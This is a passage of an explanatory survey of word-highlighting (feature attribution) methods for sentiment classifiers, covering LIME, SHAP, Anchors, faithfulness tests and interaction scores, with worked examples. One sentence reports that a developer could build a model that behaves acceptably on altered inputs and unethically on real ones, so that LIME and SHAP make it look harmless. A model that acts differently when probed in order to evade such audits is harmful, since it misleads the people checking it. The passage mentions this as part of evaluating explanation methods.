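Grouping words lowers d. Splitting the eight-token review into "the year 's best", "and" and "most unpredictable comedy" leaves three players and 2³ = 8 subsets. Madsen and colleagues also mention Partition SHAP, which is part of a widely used software library and needs about d² runs, according to the library's documentation. The average IMDb review would need roughly 32,000 runs, which is possible but slow.

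Grouping words loses detail. A reader can't tell whether "unpredictable" or "comedy" contributed more to the last group's score. If "handsome but unfulfilling" forms one group, a positive influence and a negative one can cancel out, so the group may look irrelevant even when both adjectives had strong effects. The choice of groups can therefore change what the highlight seems to show, even if every score is exact.

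Some methods do most of the computation in advance by training a second network to produce the explanations. FastSHAP, described in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, trains a network to predict Shapley values for any input. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained a network to shrink the vectors of tokens that a classifier did not need. They tested it on DNA sequences, and training took 38 passes through the data at about 20 minutes each.

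The DNA classifier's accuracy on the broadest categories was 98.4% with the less relevant tokens shrunk, compared with 99.1% on the original sequences. Inverting the masks, so that the supposedly relevant tokens shrank instead, reduced it to 46.7%. But accuracy fell to 76.4% when Berman and colleagues rounded the masks so that each token was either fully visible or fully hidden. The classifier evidently used some information from the shrunken tokens, so a display that treated them as irrelevant would be misleading.

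### Anchors

Readers can't tell from a LIME score which other texts it applies to. If "not" gets a positive score in one review, a reader may expect the same in the next, where it could have the opposite effect. For this reason, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed a different kind of explanation in *Anchors*. An anchor is a short list of words that, if kept in the text, almost always keep the model's prediction the same, whatever the other words are. For "This movie is not bad", their anchor is {"not", "bad"}.

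Two quantities describe an anchor A:

prec(A) = E_{z ~ D(z|A)} [1 if class(z) = class(x), otherwise 0]

cov(A) = E_{z ~ D} [1 if z contains A, otherwise 0]

D is a collection of altered versions of the text, and D(z|A) is the part of it that contains the anchor. Precision is the share of texts in D(z|A) that keep the original prediction. Coverage is the share of texts in D that contain the anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and look for the anchor with the highest coverage.

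The search starts with an empty list, which applies to every text, and adds one word at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most promising lists, running the model on more altered texts when needed to tell the lists apart. Because the search estimates precision from samples, the anchor is guaranteed to meet the threshold only with high probability. Finding the anchors for the paper's examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

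For the two-word function, a score of 1 counts as "positive" and each altered text keeps each word with probability one half. The empty list has a precision of only 0.75, because a quarter of the altered texts are blank. {"wonderful"} and {"engaging"} each have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. The list with both words is equally precise but has a coverage of only 0.25. The search will therefore return one of the single words, with no principled reason to choose it over the other. A reader who sees only "wonderful" highlighted may wrongly conclude that "engaging" had no influence.

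Anchors show more clearly than scores where an explanation applies, but they give less information about each word, since a word is either in the anchor or not. They also explain only the class the model predicted. When a prediction is close to the boundary between classes, almost any change can flip it, and the anchor may have to include most of the text. The 95% refers to the altered texts the method generated, which may differ from the reviews the model will process in use.

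### What to put in place of a hidden word

Every method in this family runs the model on altered texts, most of which are unlike anything in its training data. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad" after deletion. If the class score falls, the missing words may have been evidence for the class, or the model may just handle broken sentences badly.

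Suppose a classifier gives "The food was nice" a probability of 0.95 for "positive". It might give 0.60 to "The food was", 0.75 to the same sentence with a mask token at the end, and 0.05 to "The food was awful". Occlusion would then score "nice" at 0.35, 0.20 or 0.90, depending on whether the word is deleted, masked or replaced. All three scores are valid, as are those from different baselines in Integrated Gradients.

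Deleting a word also shortens the text and shifts the later words. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that such changes directly affect the explanation, and that separating their effect from that of the missing word is a major challenge.

Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the other words in place. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token for this kind of analysis and argues that it removes a word's meaning without creating unnatural inputs. That seems too optimistic. Mask tokens may have appeared in a model's early training but rarely or never when it learned to classify reviews, and the model has probably never classified a review made up mostly of them.

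*Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a demonstration from the Shapley-value software library shapiq, gives some evidence that mask tokens are not neutral. It applies Kernel SHAP to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, further trained on IMDb reviews. For "I really loved this amazing film", the software uses up to 50 of the 64 possible subsets of its words. "Amazing" gets 0.156, "loved" 0.147, "really" 0.137 and "this" −0.019. The full review scores 0.472 higher than the version with every word masked.

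The second review in the demonstration, "This movie was terrible and boring", scores 1.521 below its masked version. Both reviews have six words, so both masked versions consist of six mask tokens. On this model's scale, that supposedly blank text is much closer to the positive review than to the negative one, which leaves more room for negative words to lower the score than for positive words to raise it. The difference between the two highlights may therefore come from the mask token, but a reader could conclude that the model reacts more strongly to criticism than to praise.

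Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study this problem, which they call missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with random parts hidden. In one example, a model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible.

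Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and replaces its logits z with Wz + b. They choose the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction on a partly hidden input agrees with the original prediction on the complete input. For a two-class model, MCal learns only six numbers. It reduced the bias on medical images, tables and questions, using a Llama language model for the questions.

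It is less clear that MCal improves highlights of reviews. Sridhar and colleagues report better LIME and SHAP explanations for brain scans, not for text. The scores also describe the corrected model, not the one users rely on. MCal also trains the prediction to stay the same when words are removed, even if those words were the evidence for it.

Another approach is to make the altered texts more natural. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) compared removing a random sentence from a text with removing the same number of words at random. Removing words visibly shifted the vectors that represented the texts, while removing a sentence made little difference. For long reviews, grouping words into sentences can therefore reduce computation and keep the inputs more realistic, but it can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

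Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, kept single words as the unit and averaged over possible replacements:

v(all words except i) = Σ_w p(w | the other words) × f(x with w in place of word i)

Likely replacements count for more in the average than unlikely ones. Replacing a word instead of deleting it avoids a hole in the text, but the score then measures what the word adds beyond what its context suggests. In "a wonderful, engaging film", many likely replacements for "wonderful" are also positive, so the average class score hardly falls and "wonderful" gets a low score.

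LIME-LLM, the method of Mihaila and colleagues, uses a large language model to fill the gaps while leaving every other word unchanged. It needs only 20 altered texts per review, half of which are meant to preserve the predicted class and half to change it. Mihaila and colleagues found that the language model tended to write fluent replacements that did not change the sentiment, such as "poor" for "terrible", so they told it to avoid synonyms.

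LIME-LLM was tested on 50 sentences from SST-2 in which two people had marked the important words. The measure was the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, which is 0.5 for random scores. LIME-LLM reached 0.681, Integrated Gradients 0.665, and ordinary LIME about 0.51, hardly better than random. However, agreement with human judgments tests plausibility, not faithfulness. The language model has learned which words usually express sentiment and is given the class to aim for, so its own associations may shape the highlight.

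Madsen and colleagues report that a developer can also exploit the difference between natural and altered texts to deceive, by building a model that behaves acceptably on altered inputs and unethically on real ones. Because LIME and SHAP mostly run the model on altered inputs, they can make it look harmless.

### From newsgroup posts to language models

The early case for LIME rested partly on tests with users. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored lower on the posts (89%) but higher on the websites (69%). In the user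 test, most people without machine learning expertise could tell from the highlights which classifier would work better in the real world.

In another test, 27 graduate students looked at an image classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Ten trusted it before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

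These results show that removing words can expose a crude shortcut, but they are weaker evidence about modern text models. The newsgroup classifier ignored word order, so a post with a word missing was still an ordinary input. A transformer uses word order, so removing a word can break the sentence and make it an unusual input.

With a large language model, these methods hide words in the prompt. Many of these models were trained without a mask token, so researchers have to choose another string. Sridhar and colleagues used "UNKWORDS" with Llama. Users of a commercial model may also see only its written answer, which can vary between runs because the model picks its words partly at random. The same subset of words then lacks the single value v(S) that the Shapley formula requires. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that the usual guarantees of Shapley values may not hold for large language models.

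Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid both problems by working with the model's token probabilities. They score prompt token i as

A_i = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown)]

The denominator averages over every vocabulary token that could fill that position, weighted by the language model's own probabilities. The method needs no mask token or second model, but it does need access to those probabilities, which a chat service may not provide. The exact sum also has one term per vocabulary token. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight models but only seven prompts, so it is too early to say how well it would explain judgments of film reviews.

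## Testing whether the highlighted words are the ones the model used

Different scoring methods often highlight different words in the same review for the same model, so researchers need ways to test which highlights are faithful. They can't look up the answer because the network doesn't record which words it relied on. The most common tests delete words and measure how the output changes. Others compare the highlights with words that people marked, or set up cases where the experimenter knows in advance what the model had to use.

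### Deleting the highlighted words, or everything else

If a highlight is faithful, deleting the highlighted words should lower the class score a lot, and deleting all the other words should lower it very little. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into measures that are now standard. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets, including one of film reviews, in which people marked the words that support the correct answer. Let f_c(x) be the model's probability for the class it predicted from the text x, and let r be the highlighted words. The two measures are

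comprehensiveness = f_c(x) − f_c(x without r)

sufficiency = f_c(x) − f_c(r alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a lower value is better.

Take "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy", which the model calls positive with a probability of 0.91. Suppose that one method highlights "best" and "unpredictable", another highlights "year" and "comedy", and the model gives these probabilities for the altered texts:

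| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "best", "unpredictable" | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| "year", "comedy" | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

Here both measures favour the first highlight, but they can conflict. In the two-word function from the earlier sections, either "wonderful" or "engaging" is enough for the full score of 1. Highlighting only "wonderful" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0, because that word produces the full score by itself. Comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result here, because "engaging" keeps the score at 1 when "wonderful" is removed. Highlighting both words raises comprehensiveness to 1.

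A method could also do well on both measures by highlighting the entire text, so the test has to control the number of words. DeYoung and colleagues rank the tokens by score, apply the test to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the results. On film reviews, they compared three scoring methods and random scores for a classifier built on BERT:

| Scoring method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human-marked words (higher is better) |
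|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both erasure tests, but its scores matched people's judgments barely better than random scores did. Attention matched those judgments best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. But on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME did best on all three measures.

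LIME has an advantage in these tests because both LIME and the tests rely on the model's outputs for texts with missing words. DeYoung and colleagues presented their measures as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. Later work has found at least two serious faults in these measures.

### Broken texts

The reviews in ERASER have 774 tokens on average, so keeping the top 1% leaves about eight scattered tokens. As with the scoring methods that hide words, the output may change because the input is strange, not because evidence is missing. Comparing with random deletions helps only partly, since deleting "unpredictable" may damage a sentence in a different way from deleting "the". When LIME does well, it may be partly because it describes how the model treats texts with words missing.

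One remedy, called ROAR, is to train a new classifier on texts with the same kind of gaps, so that the gaps are no longer unusual. Wagner and Foster (2023) used ROAR to compare LIME with a gradient method in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. Aspect-based sentiment analysis means identifying the opinion about one aspect of a product or place. For example, "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired" is positive about the location and negative about the service.

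Their data were sentences from restaurant and laptop reviews, and the classifier was a version of BERT that received the aspect along with the sentence. They computed highlights with LIME, using 10,000 altered copies of each sentence, and with the L2 norm of gradient times input. Then they trained some new classifiers on only the top-ranked words and others on everything except those words. They repeated each training run twelve times because results vary with the random starting point.

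The original classifier was right 84.6% of the time. A classifier that saw no words of the sentence still reached 69.3%, mostly because positive opinions are common in the data. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained classifiers when the selection contained a quarter of the words, and also for phrases that people had marked as expressing the opinion:

| Selected words | Accuracy with only these visible | Accuracy with these hidden |
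|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| Top quarter by gradient | 79.3% | 75.1% |
| Top quarter by LIME | 82.6% | 69.3% |
| Marked sentiment expressions | 90.1% | 78.1% |

The quarter of the words that LIME highlighted contained nearly everything useful to the classifier. With those words hidden, the classifier did no better than with the whole sentence hidden, while the gradient method's quarter missed some useful words. With half or three quarters of the words visible, the two methods performed almost equally.

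More surprisingly, the last row shows that a classifier that saw only the marked expressions was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than one that saw full sentences. Wagner and Foster conclude that the original classifier was not making full use of these expressions. Sentences with several opinions seem to be part of the reason. When the classifier saw the expressions for every aspect in the sentence, and not just the relevant one, accuracy fell to 87.5%, so opinions about other aspects had been hurting accuracy. Hiding the expressions for every aspect lowered accuracy to 72.8%, compared with 78.1% when only those for the relevant aspect were hidden. The classifier had therefore also been using opinions about, for example, the food to judge the service, which works when a customer liked or disliked both.

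Some of the gain may come from the marking itself. Annotators marked no words in neutral sentences such as "We had lunch in that restaurant last week", so the new classifier can learn that a sentence with every word hidden is probably neutral.

The same row also shows a weakness of retraining. The people who marked the expressions knew nothing about the classifier, yet their selection beats LIME's when only the selected words are visible. Wagner and Foster argue that retraining still measures sufficiency and comprehensiveness. But a new classifier can learn from words the original ignored, so its accuracy is direct evidence of how informative the selected words are and only indirect evidence of whether the original classifier relied on them.

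### Highlights that keep more words

The other fault affects a newer group of tests that don't delete words outright. Ranking tokens and cutting the list at 10% or 20% ignores the sizes of the scores, so Zhao and Shan proposed softer versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Higher values are better on both. Soft sufficiency keeps each token's vector with probability s_i, the token's score between 0 and 1, and otherwise replaces it with zeros. It is higher when the output stays close to the original. Soft comprehensiveness reverses the probabilities, so high-scoring tokens are the most likely to be zeroed, and it is higher when the output changes more.

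The number of tokens that survive the sufficiency test is, on average, the sum of the scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows that this gives an unfair advantage to methods with generally high scores, because the model sees more of the text. On IMDb reviews with a Llama model, the original test gave these results:

| Scoring method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
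|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |

Random scores contain no information about the model, but they came second, ahead of Integrated Gradients, because they kept more than four times as many words.

The paper's correction is to raise every score to a power α, choosing α for each highlight so that the average score equals a fixed value π:

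(1/n) Σ_i s_i^α = π

For example, suppose a four-token text has the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. They sum to 1, so the test keeps one token on average. Raising each score to the power α = 0.5 gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so the test now keeps an average of 1.6 of the four tokens, or π = 0.4. A competing highlight with scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has the same average, so the two can be compared. The order of the tokens within each highlight is unchanged. The paper repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarises the results as the area under the curve.

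With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, Llama and Mistral, as they should. But on comprehensiveness, averaged over five datasets, random scores still beat at least two real methods on each model. On SST-2's short review sentences, they ranked first on one model and second on the other. Either several popular methods are poor at finding the words these models use, or comprehensiveness is still a poor measure of how well a method finds them.

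On SST-2 with Llama, most methods did better than random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept about 50% to 65% of the words. The paper leaves open whether the models need that much context to do the task at all, or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

Controlling the number of words doesn't make the inputs natural. Transformers also recompute their attention when the input changes. If "engrossing" is removed, the model may give more attention to "never boring", a phrase it had barely used before. The test then shows which words the model could use, which may not be the ones it used on the original text. The paper also includes a version that freezes the attention weights at their original values, which comes closer to testing how the model treated the original text.

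### Agreement with people

Comparing highlights with words that people marked avoids altered texts altogether, but it measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

Low agreement can also result from how long the highlights are and whether their words are adjacent. Wagner and Foster found that LIME and the gradient method matched the sentiment expressions people had marked only slightly better than a highlight of the whole sentence did. But the methods' highlights covered a fixed share of each sentence, while the marked expressions varied in length. Wagner and Foster measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted words that were marked with the share of marked words that were highlighted. When they chose the best length for each sentence, it rose from about 0.6 to 0.81 for gradients and 0.84 for LIME. People also marked continuous phrases in 82% of cases, while the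 methods mostly picked scattered words.

Both methods also often highlighted words such as "food" and "service", which annotators had left out because they express no opinion. A classifier needs such words to match each opinion to an aspect, so highlighting them may be faithful.

Agreement was far lower in *SAINT*, a multilingual study by Yimam, Belay and colleagues. One trained annotator per language marked positive and negative phrases in about 1,500 to 1,900 online posts in each of Amharic, English, German and Hausa. The researchers then trained sentiment classifiers and compared the annotations with the signs of Integrated Gradients scores. The F1 scores ranged from about 6% for English to about 24% for German.

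These numbers are weak evidence about whether Integrated Gradients is faithful. Yimam and colleagues note that it can give positive and negative scores to neighbouring words, whereas their annotators had to give each phrase a single label. Some of the classifiers were also poor, and when a classifier gets the sentiment wrong, a faithful highlight will usually differ from that of a person who got it right. Converting scores to labels probably lowered the numbers too, because a threshold of zero labels almost every word positive or negative, while people mark only some words.

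In the same study, large language models did better when asked to label the sentiment words directly. After seeing three examples, GPT-4.1-mini reached 44% on Amharic, 43% on German and 35% on English. But it labelled the text without access to the classifiers, so its answers could not explain what the classifiers had done. Agreement with human annotations is therefore a weak test of faithfulness, because an outside system can match them better than a real explanation does.

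### Agreement between highlights

Methods also give conflicting results, as they did for the name "eastwood". *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) links the large number of competing methods to the lack of an agreed definition of attribution.

Even a single method can highlight different parts of the input when the same model is retrained. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained nine copies of the same speech model for each of several tasks, changing only the random seed. The copies were at least 99% accurate and nearly always gave the same answers. But when two copies were compared, the top-scoring 20% of the input mostly overlapped by less than 60%, while random highlights would overlap by about 20%. For LIME on very short slices of sound, the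 overlap was often barely above chance.

The results improved considerably when the researchers hid whole words and the task was to understand a spoken command. A command to turn on the lights, for example, depends on particular words, which leaves less room for the copies to differ, whereas almost any part of a recording can identify the speaker. Film reviews probably fall in between, since a few words can decide the sentiment but reviewers often repeat themselves.

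Shen and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that the methods are unreliable, because they assume that such similar models use similar cues. But two copies could reach the same answers by relying on different parts of a redundant input, in which case faithful highlights should differ. Finding out which is true requires a model whose cues are known.

### Planting the answer

Bastings and colleagues created such models for their planted-token test. One version of the test uses two made-up tokens, "zeroa" and "onea", and works as follows:

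1. Insert both tokens at random positions in copies of real reviews. If "zeroa" comes first, label the review negative, and if "onea" comes first, label it positive, regardless of what the reviewer wrote.
2. Add these reviews to the training data, making it 20% larger. Also put just one of the tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing their labels, so that neither token is informative alone.
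3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new reviews that all contain the pair.
5. Compute highlights for the classifier trained on the mixed data, and check whether the planted tokens have the highest scores.

Under this rule, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is negative, while the same review with "zeroa" alone keeps its positive label.

Step 4 provides evidence, which other tests lack, that the classifiers learned the rule. On reviews with planted tokens, classifiers trained on mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Those trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in the reviews gave away the label. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed.

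The main measure is the share of the k planted tokens that appear among the k highest scores, averaged over all reviews:

precision = (planted tokens in the top k) / k

If the top two tokens are "zeroa" and "fun", the precision for that review is 0.5. The researchers also tried a single token that determines the class, and a token that counts only when another special token is present. They tested BERT and a BiLSTM, the older kind of network from the debate about attention. The table gives their results on SST-2, using a mask or unknown-word token as the baseline for Integrated Gradients:

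| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | BiLSTM, single token | BiLSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

For the ordered pair, the method that works best on BERT works worst on the BiLSTM, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because some of its connections let signals skip layers, but they didn't test this.

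Changing the dataset can affect a method's score just as much. On the BiLSTM with a single planted token, the L2 norm of the gradient scored 0.95 on SST-2 and 1.00 on IMDb, but only 0.37 on a dataset of toxic comments. Gradient times input found every planted token in the BiLSTM's IMDb reviews when there was only one, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the planted token depended on a second one. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that finds an easy cue will also find harder ones.

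Precision also doesn't measure how far down the ranking a method puts the tokens it misses. On toxic comments with an ordered pair, the L2 norm and the mean of the gradient had similar precision for the BiLSTM, 0.56 and 0.60. But the lower-ranked token of the pair was at rank 13 on average with the L2 norm and rank 21 with the mean. The mean tended to rank one token near the top and the other much lower.

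Planted shortcuts resemble some real ones. For example, sentiment classifiers trained on IMDb can learn to rely on a rating such as "7 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. But real cues are rarely as clean as "zeroa" and "onea", which had no earlier meaning and always indicated the correct label. Each result also comes from a single trained model. The advice to use the L2 norm when looking for simple token cues in BERT seems sound, but there is little reason to extend it to other models or less clean cues without repeating the test.

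### When the source of an answer is known

Question answering offers another way to know what a model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave language models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. For example, a model that would normally answer that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport is given a passage that places them in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it relied on memory. When the model is given two passages that name different cities, its answer also shows which passage it used.

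The researchers tested occlusion, Integrated Gradients, attention and a new method called MechLight on five models. MechLight searches for the attention head, one of many parallel attention units in each layer, that most favours the model's answer over its rival, and displays that head's weights. The researchers checked whether the five highest scores in the passage could predict whether the model had used the passage. In the typical case, occlusion removed about 20% of the uncertainty about this and MechLight about 17%. Integrated Gradients and attention removed only about 9%, even though both had scored high on erasure tests.

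This is important evidence that a good erasure score doesn't prove a highlight will answer a user's question. Integrated Gradients did much better on another task in the same study. With one contradicting passage, it often ranked the answer word among the top three tokens. But it could highlight "Ankara" without making clear whether the model had taken the answer from the passage.

All four methods got worse as passages became longer, and when the input contained two passages, their position also affected the methods. In long inputs, occlusion and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later passage, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages didn't remove the effect. Sun and colleagues could not tell how much of it came from the models and how much from the methods.

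They also read 50 failures from each of their four datasets, in which a model copied its answer from the passage but the answer was missing from the top five tokens. Sometimes the highlight fell on punctuation or common words such as "The". In longer passages it often fell on names and descriptions next to the answer, and in others on words from the question, such as "Who".

MechLight had the best results overall, but the comparison may favor it. It requires both possible answers in advance and chooses a head based on which one the model gave. This alone could make its highlights differ between cases where the model used the passage and cases where it relied on memory. The test isn't easy to apply to reviews, because a sentiment classifier's competing answers, "positive" and "negative", don't indicate which part of a review the model used.

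### Finding the tokens without finding the rule

A method can pass the planted-token test without showing how the model uses the tokens. In the ordered-pair version, the L2 norm ranked "zeroa" and "onea" highest for BERT in essentially every review, whether "zeroa" came first, making the answer negative, or "onea" came first, making it positive. A developer would correctly learn from the highlighting that both tokens matter, but not that their order decides the class or that either token alone has no effect.

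To discover the rule, the developer would have to compare reviews or swap the tokens and run the model again. This is easy with two conspicuous made-up words but much harder when the rule involves ordinary language. For example, when "service" is highlighted in a restaurant review, the score doesn't show whether the classifier treated the word as a sign of complaint or used it to find the relevant opinion.

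Bastings and colleagues planted particular tokens as shortcuts because a highlight can point to tokens. They doubted that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen coloured words, and they state that highlights show neither a model's logic nor the interactions between its inputs. Their test can establish that a method found the right words, but only for cues that consist of words.

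## What one number per word leaves out

A word's effect on a classifier often depends on the words around it. "Bad" makes most reviews look more negative, but in "not bad" it is part of a compliment. A highlight gives "bad" only one score, so the scoring method has to combine both roles in that score.

### Two models with the same highlight

Take a review that reads just "not bad", and two models that score how positive it is:

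| Visible words | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| "bad" | −2 | −0.25 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 |

Model A handles negation, scoring "not" and "bad" as negative on their own but "not bad" as positive. Model B adds up fixed points for each word, 1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad".

For Model A, averaging over both orders of adding the words gives these Shapley values:

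"not": ½ × (−0.5 − 0) + ½ × (1 − (−2)) = 1.25

"bad": ½ × (−2 − 0) + ½ × (1 − (−0.5)) = −0.25

In Model B the order makes no difference, so the Shapley values are the points, 1.25 and −0.25. Both models get the same highlight, with "not" strongly positive and "bad" slightly negative, and scores that add up to 1.

The models behave differently when the text changes. Deleting "bad" lowers Model A's score from 1 to −0.5 but raises Model B's to 1.25. A reader who sees "bad" in a faint negative colour would probably expect its deletion to raise the score, which is wrong for Model A. Model B would also rate "not good" 1.25 points higher than "good", a serious fault that its highlighting of "not bad" does not reveal.

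Many other models produce this same highlight. For any number c, a model can give "not" alone a score of 1.25 − c/2, "bad" alone a score of −0.25 − c/2, and the two together the sum of those scores plus c. The Shapley values are 1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad" whatever c is. Model A has c = 3.5 and Model B has c = 0. Deleting "bad" changes the score by 0.25 − c/2, which can be any number, depending on c.

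Occlusion does separate A from B. It gives "not" 3 and "bad" 1.5 in Model A, because removing either word lowers the score. But it can't separate A from a third model that starts at −3.5 for the blank text and adds 3 for "not" and 1.5 for "bad". This model only adds points, yet its occlusion scores are the same as A's. A better formula for token scores would not solve this, because a text of d words has 2^d class scores, one for each set of visible words, and d numbers can't describe them all unless the model is very simple.

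### Measuring the missing part

What the highlight of Model A leaves out is an interaction, an effect of two words together that is not the sum of their separate effects. For a two-word text, it is

I(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

where v is again the class score for the visible words, and ∅ means that none are visible. For Model A, this is 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 3.5. The separate scores add up to −2.5, the phrase scores 1, and the interaction is the difference. For Model B, it is 1 − 1.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.

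Three numbers fully describe how Model A scores these two words: −0.5 for "not", −2 for "bad" and an extra 3.5 when they appear together. The Shapley value splits the 3.5 equally between them, so "not" gets −0.5 + 1.75 = 1.25 and appears to be positive, although on its own it lowers the score.

Interactions can also be negative. In the earlier example, where either "wonderful" or "engaging" was enough for the full score, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second word adds nothing. The Shapley value splits this loss as well. If any one of n words is enough for the full score, each gets 1/n. When a critic calls a film "dull, tedious, boring and slow", each adjective may get a quarter of the score it would have had alone, and a reader could mistake the four faintly highlighted words for weak evidence.

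*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes a network that gives a high output when exactly one of two features is present and a low output when both or neither are. When both are present, Integrated Gradients scores each feature zero, the same as for a blank input. If the high output is 1 and the low output is 0, the interaction between the features is −2, which shows that two strong effects have cancelled out.

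Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The score of token i is itself a function of the whole input, so the method can work out how much of that score comes from token j:

Γ_ij(x) = IG_j(IG_i(x))

The results form a d-by-d table. Each off-diagonal entry is the interaction between two tokens, and each diagonal entry is what remains of a token's score after subtracting its interactions with other tokens. The table as a whole satisfies completeness.

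Applying this to Model A requires class scores for inputs that are partly present. Let f(x1, x2) = −0.5x1 − 2x2 + 3.5x1x2, which matches A's scores for all four texts. Here is how three methods divide the total:

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values or Integrated Gradients | 1.25 | −0.25 | none | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.375 | −1.125 | 1.75 | 1 |
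| Formula for I(i, j) | −0.5 | −2 | 3.5 | 1 |

Both methods detect an interaction between the words, but one estimates it to be twice as large as the other does. Integrated Hessians also gives "not" a positive score of its own, although Model A gives "not" alone −0.5. So the size of an interaction, like the size of a token score, depends on how the method divides credit.

The interaction between "not" and "bad" also depends on the baseline, which is the model's score for an empty review. The third model above, which starts at −3.5, gives the same score as Model A on every text except the blank one. Yet its interaction is 1 + 0.5 + 2 − 3.5 = 0, which means the two words don't interact at all.

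### Negation in trained models

Interaction scores have revealed differences between sentiment models. Janizek and colleagues compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network, which processes short stretches of neighbouring words, classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, even though "bad" alone counted as negative. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". DistilBERT also had a large positive interaction between "painfully" and "funny", which token scores alone would not have shown.

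The researchers selected these few sentences. Their quantitative test used simulated data in which the correct answer was a sum of 20 known pair effects. When they removed the pairs that Integrated Hessians ranked highest and retrained the network, its error rose faster than it did with most competing methods. This is good evidence that the method can find interactions, but not that it finds the right ones in reviews.

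Some existing sentiment models also add up the effects of negation words. *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023) found that a convolutional model combined the scores of "not" and the next word linearly. Unlike Model B, the model had learned a negative score for "not", because the word is more common in negative reviews. This works for "not good" but not for "not bad". The study also tested 65 Stanford treebank phrases beginning with "not", "never" or "hardly". Removing the negation word always raised the score, even when the rest of the phrase was negative.

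*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) measured negation in an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. It took the score of a whole phrase and subtracted the scores of the negation word and the phrase it negates. The results clearly differed between positive phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and negative phrases such as "isn't very interesting". When occlusion scores were used instead of the paper's own, the two groups overlapped around zero, so many negations would have gone unnoticed.

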